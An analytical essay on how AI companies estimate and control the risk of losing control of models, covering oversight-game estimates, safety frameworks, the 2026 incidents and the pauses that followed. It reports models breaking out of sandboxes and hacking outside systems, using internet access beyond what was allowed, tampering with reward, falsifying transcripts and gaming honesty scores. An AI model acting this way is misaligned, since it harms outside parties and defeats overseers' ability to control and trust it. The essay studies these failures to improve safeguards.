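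The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues give the estimate as less than 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, citing a 1959 interview with Compton. The two figures differ by a factor of about 90.

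To make a start on the calculation, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking they used to measure general ability. This gave them a line for each side of each game, showing how skill rises with general ability.

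A weak overseer can sometimes do better by working in stages. People use an AI they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, and once they trust that one, it oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the chances of success at each stage and looked for the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance. When the final AI was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, that chance ranged from 9.4 to 51.7 percent, depending on the game. Even the highest figure is unimpressive, because it comes from a game in which a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

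If these games were a fair model of reality, the Compton constant for a gap of that size would be between 48 and 91 percent. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated the danger to be 90 percent.

But the games are far from realistic. The models tried to escape because the researchers told them to, so the results show how well an AI could escape if it tried, not whether it would try. The calculation also assumes that the lines stay straight for stronger models, that success at one stage doesn't affect the next, and that a chatbot ranking is a good measure of general ability. It further assumes that a company would rely on this kind of oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using such methods in production. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, and want researchers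 to repeat the work in more realistic settings to get a better estimate.

Their point about repeated risks is more useful for now. The chance of losing control builds up over time, as the chance of a break-out does over many hacking tests. If people have a 1 percent chance of losing control each time they take a certain risk, the chance that they still have control falls to one half after about 69 times. A company that takes the risk every month reaches that point in less than six years, while one that takes it every year reaches it in about 69. A company may not know how to make each occasion safer, but it can usually decide to take the risk less often.

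### Is a guess better than no number?

People who estimate the probability directly, without using the games, disagree widely. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the chance of losing control negligible, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 20 percent. A safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

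Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that claims about this potential don't define the risk. One common definition of risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. Benthall thinks "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard, and asks what outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction. This complaint is fair for many forecasts of doom, but it doesn't apply to every estimate of accident risk. If engineers estimate the chance that an agent in a particular sandbox will reach an outside network, everyone can agree afterward on whether it did.

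The main objection, even for a well-defined event, is that these numbers are guesses and that putting them in a formula makes them look more reliable than they are. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favor risk estimates but admit that a company could use the uncertainty to get the answer it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility". It could do this without an obvious lie. If an analyst halves each of four uncertain probabilities that are multiplied together, the final figure becomes 16 times smaller, and each change may look reasonable on its own.

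Every decision to go ahead already implies a numerical estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they train or release a model, whether or not they state it. Suppose a test is worth $1 million and a break-out would do $1 billion of harm. A company that weighs both and runs the test is acting as if the chance of a break-out were below one in 1,000. If the company doesn't write that number down, its decision still rests on a guess, and the guess is harder for anyone else to criticize.

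This reply is correct, but it shows that a calculated number often doesn't need to be accurate, which doesn't make the number accurate. If the engineers' honest range is from one in a million to one in 10,000, they can run the test without settling on a figure. If the range is from one in 100,000 to one in 100, they can't tell from the calculation whether to run it, and a single figure from the middle would hide that. So companies should publish the range and the assumptions along with any headline number. Koessler and colleagues also suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the result.

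### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An estimate changes a decision only if the company knows how much risk it will accept. A risk threshold defines that limit directly, and a company that sets one in advance can't decide afterward that whatever level of risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits like these, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

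Even these industries have not agreed on what is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Limits also differ in how many hazards they cover. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI company with separate, equal limits for ten hazards could meet them all and still run a total risk ten times as high as any one limit.

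AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as a given skill at hacking. They do this because testers can measure how well a model performs on hacking tasks, even with imperfect tests, much more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a disaster. But ability is only a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to great harm, and seldom how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be far too strict or far too loose.

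They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Suppose a company will accept a one in 10,000 chance per test that an agent escapes its sandbox undetected, and its monitor independently misses one escape in 20. The company can then tolerate an agent that escapes once in 500 tests. It can measure how often agents of different skill levels escape from a sealed copy of the sandbox, and set the capability threshold at the level where they start to exceed that rate. It can then check the next model's skill against that threshold without repeating the whole calculation.

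Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. That makes sense when outsiders bear most of the harm, but a regulator would then have to check the companies' estimates or produce its own.

Another weakness of capability thresholds is that they apply only to the model, while the risk of an accident in a company's own work also depends on the network, the tools and the staff. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, the models broke in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex flaws. A less capable model might have done the same if given the same open connection. A company could therefore keep all its models below a threshold for advanced hacking and still have this kind of accident.

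## What do AI companies now check before they train, test, use or release a model?

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from their models. These frameworks follow a similar basic procedure. The company names a severe harm that a model could cause or help someone cause, and describes how capable a model would have to be to do so. It then tests new models for that level of capability. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards before going further, and someone decides whether they are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, as well as plans to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities.

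### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure it, people could not do the same damage without frontier AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. Three abilities meet these conditions in the April 2025 version, and each has two thresholds.

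| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering for a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
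| Improving AI | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for months |

Before OpenAI releases a model that may be very good at hacking, it runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff also write a report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, changing the plan, or testing the safeguards further. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this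 advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The test scores only inform the decision, but the rule for High models is binding. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The rule also shifts some of the burden of proof, since the group has to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. Under the stricter rule for Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards such a model would need.

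However, only OpenAI's own promise commits it to following the framework. The leaders who can reject the group's advice also run the company that wrote the rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it promised a revision.

### How other developers' frameworks differ

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a similar commitment to halt development if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Its argument was mostly about what competitors would do while it paused.

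Anthropic also publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for protecting its models from theft and sabotage, preventing dangerous uses, keeping models from causing harm on their own, and proposing ways for governments to manage AI risk. The goals and reports give outsiders something specific to criticize and may well improve Anthropic's decisions, but they are a weaker constraint than a promise to stop.

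The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Once a model reaches a relevant level, staff review a safety case before releasing it to the public. For the AI research levels, they also review one before large-scale internal deployment. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model or, in some cases, use it inside the company.

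Under its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a major cyberattack, and considers whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. Meta would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical-risk one until it had reduced the risk. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that models should not cross. The laboratory is a research institute, so its framework does not bind China's commercial developers.

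### Why these rules did not prevent the July accidents

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI's framework probably did not require an assessment of this model. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as agents that it only uses internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI can also choose to assess a model during development if its forecasts point to a severe risk. A mid-sized research model in a routine test could easily have fallen outside all of these categories.

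The framework's testing step also creates a hazard. To find out the worst a malicious user could do, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and gives it the best tools available. Anthropic also reduces its models' safeguards in hacking tests. This is a sensible way to measure ability, since refusals would hide how well a model can hack. But a company that tests this way will often run its models in their most dangerous form before it knows which safeguards they need.

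OpenAI had foreseen part of this problem. When it explained its High threshold for hacking in 2025, it warned that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But it required safeguards against a misbehaving model only for "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't include hacking tests.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a similar gap. It explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and counts harm from developing a model as well as from releasing it. But its assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model will get around oversight.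 It is not clear that they apply to models still being trained or tested.

Monitoring had gaps in much the same places. In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training or test run in which models used tools. Anthropic had monitored some dangerous tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations," above all those by outside firms.

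### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on the research network in any job where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. The other jobs stayed off while staff reviewed them one at a time, and each resumed only once somebody had shown that it was safe.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model unrelated to the attack, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

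On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research network and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the models would behave well. Other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent.

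The framework probably influenced OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra, since OpenAI cited its rules for Critical models at the time. But those rules require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it halted only part of it. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest controls the company had.

In its governance framework, OpenAI had said that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. This is the better policy for dangerous abilities, and it could apply to Astra even if OpenAI had not confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI's new controls may have been the safeguards the rule called for, but if so, OpenAI was writing the standard while already working with a model that might need it. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it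 had not yet done so when it announced the pause.

### What it costs to watch the models

Under the August rules, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. Simple detectors scan everything the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. With the same computing budget, the company's agents could therefore do about a sixth less work.

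That is a substantial sacrifice for a company that is always short of computers, and it is better evidence that OpenAI's priorities have changed than any statement about taking safety seriously.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could carry on for an hour even if everyone follows the rules. Fortune (2026) describes the pause that follows as automatic, but OpenAI says the teams are "expected to pause the activity". That is a weaker safeguard because staff can decide not to pause, as they did on June 27.

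### The September pause

The new system had its first known serious trial on September 20. An agent in training, working on a task that involved searching for information, found a gap in the network settings that let it send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the job did not stop for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites OpenAI's account.

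If this alert belonged to the most serious class, OpenAI far exceeded its own 30-minute limit. As in June, detection was fast but the decision to stop was slow.

After that, OpenAI became much more cautious. It paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and blocked the route at two independent layers of the network. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models, so the pause seems to have affected staff's everyday work too.

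This pause is in some ways more impressive than the longer one in August, because asking a chatbot some questions is a small offense compared with breaking into another company. OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable models because of a near miss, as someone who wanted it to give accidents more weight would have hoped.

OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. The company said that alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure were not yet good enough to allow such access, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). The rule is binding and, unlike a capability threshold, works even if nobody has measured a model's hacking skill correctly.

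### OpenAI's rules for each stage

On November 18, OpenAI published a fuller set of rules that divides a model's life into three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes cut off from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own good behavior, filters that block dangerous activity, and monitoring |
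| External deployment | In products for the public | The model's own good behavior, filters, and investigations after the fact |

On paper, the reviews shift the burden of proof, because a model can't move to the next stage until it passes. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

The strictest containment applies at the research stage, although people usually assume a model is safest before release. OpenAI gives three reasons. Research models have not finished their safety training. Researchers also use them on a larger scale than customers do; for example, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Finally, models in training take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

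OpenAI also has its most capable models keep trying to break out of the research network, so that staff can find weaknesses first. The company probably learns more about its safeguards from these attempts than it would from a checklist written by people.

If monitoring finds that a research model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI has also built a central system for halting jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself fails. It works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function.

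However, the 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job. On September 20, the job ran for two and a half hours mainly because the decision took so long, and a faster switch would have saved very little time. The automatic stop matters more for this sort of accident because nobody has to resist the temptation to let a useful run continue.

OpenAI describes moving a model into internal deployment as a major change in risk. Before this step, it tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Staff who use the company's coding agent generally have to turn on a tool that checks for risky actions and sends them back for approval. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that by early September OpenAI had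 introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use of Astra.

The move from research to internal deployment looks like the weakest part of the design. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI does not think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage. Once the model moves to internal deployment, OpenAI loosens the containment and relies on alignment more. The main change in between is that the model has passed some tests, which it may have recognized as tests. Anthropic found that its own audits had given no warning of the misbehavior in its hacking incidents. Monitoring continues after the move, but the model can now reach the company's source code and the internet for legitimate reasons.

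Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during internal deployment. These checks can stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had invested heavily in the model and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

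OpenAI also lets any employee propose that it disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

### Anthropic checks what it trains models on

Anthropic had begun to tighten its training before the July accidents. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its work even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to score well on honesty by adding many disclaimers. Staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

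By spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use because they were broken, misconfigured or easy to cheat on. It put the flagged tasks back into use only after fixing them. A repaired task now has to pass a new certification before anyone can use it in another training run.

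Anthropic tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real tasks that models could cheat on. It then put the model into simulations, some based on the summer's accidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems, and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training didn't behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

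This is good evidence that checking training tasks can prevent accidents as well as improve test scores. It fits what OpenAI found when it reviewed the training of its research model. But Anthropic had gathered the bad tasks together, whereas ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones. The experiment shows what cheating can teach a model, but not how much cheating contributed to the real incidents.

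The checks also depend on people taking them seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so bad tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each reassigned team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic did this because its models had become attractive to thieves and its older access controls could not keep up with the number of agents it was using internally. The move came before the July incidents, which people sometimes say prompted it, and most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

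### Anthropic's changes since July

After finding its hacking incidents, Anthropic stopped outside firms from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios reports that the training pauses were meant to give the company time to set up real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes.

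Anthropic's new monitor for tests blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. This binding control is better for a fast-moving agent than an alert that gives staff half an hour to decide what to do. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model that lost reward whenever the monitor caught it might learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest tasks stayed paused until someone could check them by hand.

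Outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of rules. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and the firm should confirm this before every evaluation. The firm should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor should watch throughout and end any run that breaks the limits of the exercise.

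Some of the rules address the summer's mistakes. Testers should confirm that a task is solvable. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, models were told they had no access when they did.

The rules still allowed some tests with internet access provided Anthropic and the outside firm could find a reliable way to stop a model that went out of bounds. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like OpenAI's ban in training, the suspension is a simple, binding rule that the company adopted after more selective precautions proved inadequate.

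Anthropic has also added a pre-release test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking task it cannot solve within the rules. The test checks for one kind of recklessness that Anthropic's earlier audits missed. Its results would be less reassuring if future models could recognize it, and Anthropic admits that finding the most worrying behavior before release is still difficult.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

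Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. This speedup matters for accidents because a company whose models improve faster has less time to learn how each one behaves, and its old test results go out of date sooner.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in its estimate of the speedup, because its models were reaching the top of the tests it used to track their progress, which makes further improvement hard to measure.

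On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. The policy allows this if Anthropic either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because by the time a company had firmly measured a doubling in speed, it would already have been working at that speed for some time with safeguards meant for a slower pace. But a forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement, and a company could also use one to decide that a threshold is still far away. Even an early declaration is mainly a warning, because Anthropic had dropped its general promise to halt development nine months earlier.

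## What would it take to show that a training run is safe enough?

Under most AI companies' rules, work goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. In some other industries, a company must show beforehand that its work is safe enough by making a safety case, which sets out an argument and the evidence for it. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier developers work toward safety cases for their training runs.

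### Where safety cases come from

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry adopted them after the disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a system of written work permits that should have prevented this, but staff had become lax about it. A government inspector had visited the month before and noticed nothing seriously wrong.

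Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended making operators work out the hazards of their own platforms instead of only following detailed rules. Regulations passed in 1992 require the operator of an offshore installation to write a safety case and have the regulator accept it before running the installation.

This moves the burden of proof to the operator, who now has to persuade the regulator that the work is safe enough. Missing evidence counts against the operator, whereas before the disaster an inspector had to find a fault to stop the work.

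A safety case has four main parts. The scope defines the system or activity, the setting and the period. The claim is what the case is meant to show, usually that the risk is acceptably low. The evidence includes test results, inspections and records, and the argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim.

People easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize an AI example for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports such a claim only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's ability and the model was not holding back, so anyone who relies on the score has to argue for both.

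### A case for one training run

Suppose a company wants to spend three weeks training an agent on 50,000 programming tasks, in sandboxes without internet access. The scope is this model, these tasks, this network and these three weeks. The top claim is that the agent is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company during the run. The supporting argument is that it could do so only if it tried to reach outside systems, got out of its sandbox, and carried on long enough to do damage, and that each of these is unlikely.

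| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training will not teach the agent to attack other systems | Reviewers checked 1,000 tasks at random and found none that rewarded this | The other 49,000 tasks may include bad ones |
| The agent cannot get out of its sandbox | A copy of the model tried 10,000 times and always failed | The copy dates from before the training |
| Monitoring software will stop the job before the agent does damage | Staff staged 200 break-outs, and the software stopped 196 within a minute | A real break-out may be harder to spot |

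The check of the tasks is less reassuring than it looks, because the run could still contain about 150 bad tasks even if a random sample of 1,000 turned up none. Anthropic needed only 80 flawed tasks to produce a model that broke out of a simulated sandbox, although it trained that model on nothing else.

The sandbox is probably the weakest part of the argument, even though it seems to have the best evidence. The run is meant to make the agent a better programmer, and that skill also helps it find flaws in a sandbox. The 10,000 failed attempts are evidence about the model at the start of training, but the claim covers the whole run.

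The authors could fix much of this by narrowing the scope to the first three days. The company would then stop the run, have the newly trained copy attack the sandbox, and continue only if that attack also failed. This would take longer, but the authors would no longer have to predict what three weeks of training will do.

None of the evidence in the table would reveal a common cause of failure either, such as a stolen administrator login.

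If staff had no time to stage the break-outs, the run would have to wait until they did.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published its guidelines on September 28, 2026, during the pause that followed a research model's escape onto the internet. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

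For now, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before a company starts or continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what this involves. The documents cover the same three layers as the example: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. Agents find and repair flawed training tasks, and staff track whether the model has learned to recognize tests and adjust its behavior. Teams keep attacking the sandboxes to find weaknesses. The company also stores records of its agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, a sensible precaution after agents in July learned to falsify parts of their transcripts.

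Someone outside the training team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research vice president or head of department, any of whom can veto the run.

If each leader can veto a run, the most cautious leader decides, which reverses the unilateralist's curse. With the same random errors as in the earlier example of the curse, one leader would approve a harmful run 16 percent of the time, but three leaders would all approve it only 0.4 percent of the time. However, three leaders would also block 40 percent of runs that are beneficial by the same amount, compared with 16 percent for one leader. Both effects are probably smaller in practice, because the leaders all read the same document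 and so are likely to make similar errors.

The leaders of a run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this. That makes sense, since someone whose career depends only on finishing runs has a reason to accept a weak safety case. But if a reported incident damages a leader's review, the leader has a reason to keep quiet about it. The reviews would work better if they rewarded people for finding problems.

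If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This would help if an alarm went off at night and nobody saw it, but in both June and September, OpenAI staff looked into the alarm and the work continued.

A rule that seems more useful requires staff to start a plan to pause every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. If OpenAI had approved its training runs in May on the written claim that agents could not reach the internet, the team that saw forbidden internet access that month would have had clear proof that the claim was false, and somebody would have had to stop the runs or openly break the rule.

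OpenAI wants researchers to respond to a serious incident by running experiments that identify which parts of the training caused the behavior. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company should be able to trace every use it has made of a misaligned model, such as grading other models or generating their training data. Otherwise, it might shut down the misaligned model but keep using that model's grades or data to train new ones.

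The guidelines have obvious gaps. They require documentation for training runs, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a test. The safety case also goes to internal oversight bodies and auditors rather than to the public, which is due to see the findings after a serious incident. OpenAI says it is already putting the guidelines into practice and expects to keep changing them.

### Anthropic's arguments about sabotage

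Anthropic has published arguments of this general kind, though they mostly concern the use of its models rather than individual training runs. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was mainly about Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organization's systems tampers with those systems or the organization's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model could do this by accident, for example by spoiling the results of safety research.

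Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. They called their work a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that Anthropic had met a limit set in advance. The exercise led Anthropic to revise its list of threats and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor.

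Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a fairly clear structure. Anthropic makes four claims:

- Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Its tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily while Anthropic's safeguards are in place.

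Anthropic supports the claim about training partly with experience. People had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, very widely without seeing signs of dangerous goals, and Opus 4.6 was similar. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each of its reinforcement learning environments from 0 to 100 on how likely it was to encourage power-seeking. Apart from a few cases where the grading failed, no environment scored above 18. Researchers who had tried to train misaligned models also found it hard to make them consistent or secretive. One such model readily confessed its hidden objective until the researchers gave it intensive extra training.

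The evidence about power-seeking depends on a Claude model being a good judge of how Anthropic trains Claude models. But the most important claim is that Opus 4.6 could not have fooled the tests, because the clean results mean little if it could have. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the results.

The report also left out the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not discover until August. A reader would expect such a report to discuss this kind of evidence. It doesn't refute the conclusion, because one break-in during an exercise falls well short of showing a consistent dangerous goal.

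Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expands the argument to eight claims. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the sabotage risk from "very low" to "low" because of the hacking incidents. Anthropic now calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is unknown and present across many situations. But if they do, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So the argument depends heavily on the models not having this kind of misalignment.

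Anthropic deserves credit for raising its estimate, because a safety argument is worth little if bad news never changes it. But Anthropic considers a "low" risk acceptable, and SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of Model 2, the most capable model in the report. Anthropic also published its February report after launching Opus 4.6. Critics can examine these reports, but the reports do not require the company to wait for a response before using or launching a model.

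### Do authors just confirm what they hope?

An author whose job is to show that something is safe may stop looking once the evidence seems good enough. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety." In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for it missed the danger because they had largely assumed that a type of plane flown for more than 30 years was safe.

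Anthropic's argument from its experience with Opus 4.5 is uncomfortably similar to the one for the Nimrod. It is a better argument, because many researchers had been looking for signs of trouble in the model. But a good record is still weak evidence against a failure that would be rare or hard to notice.

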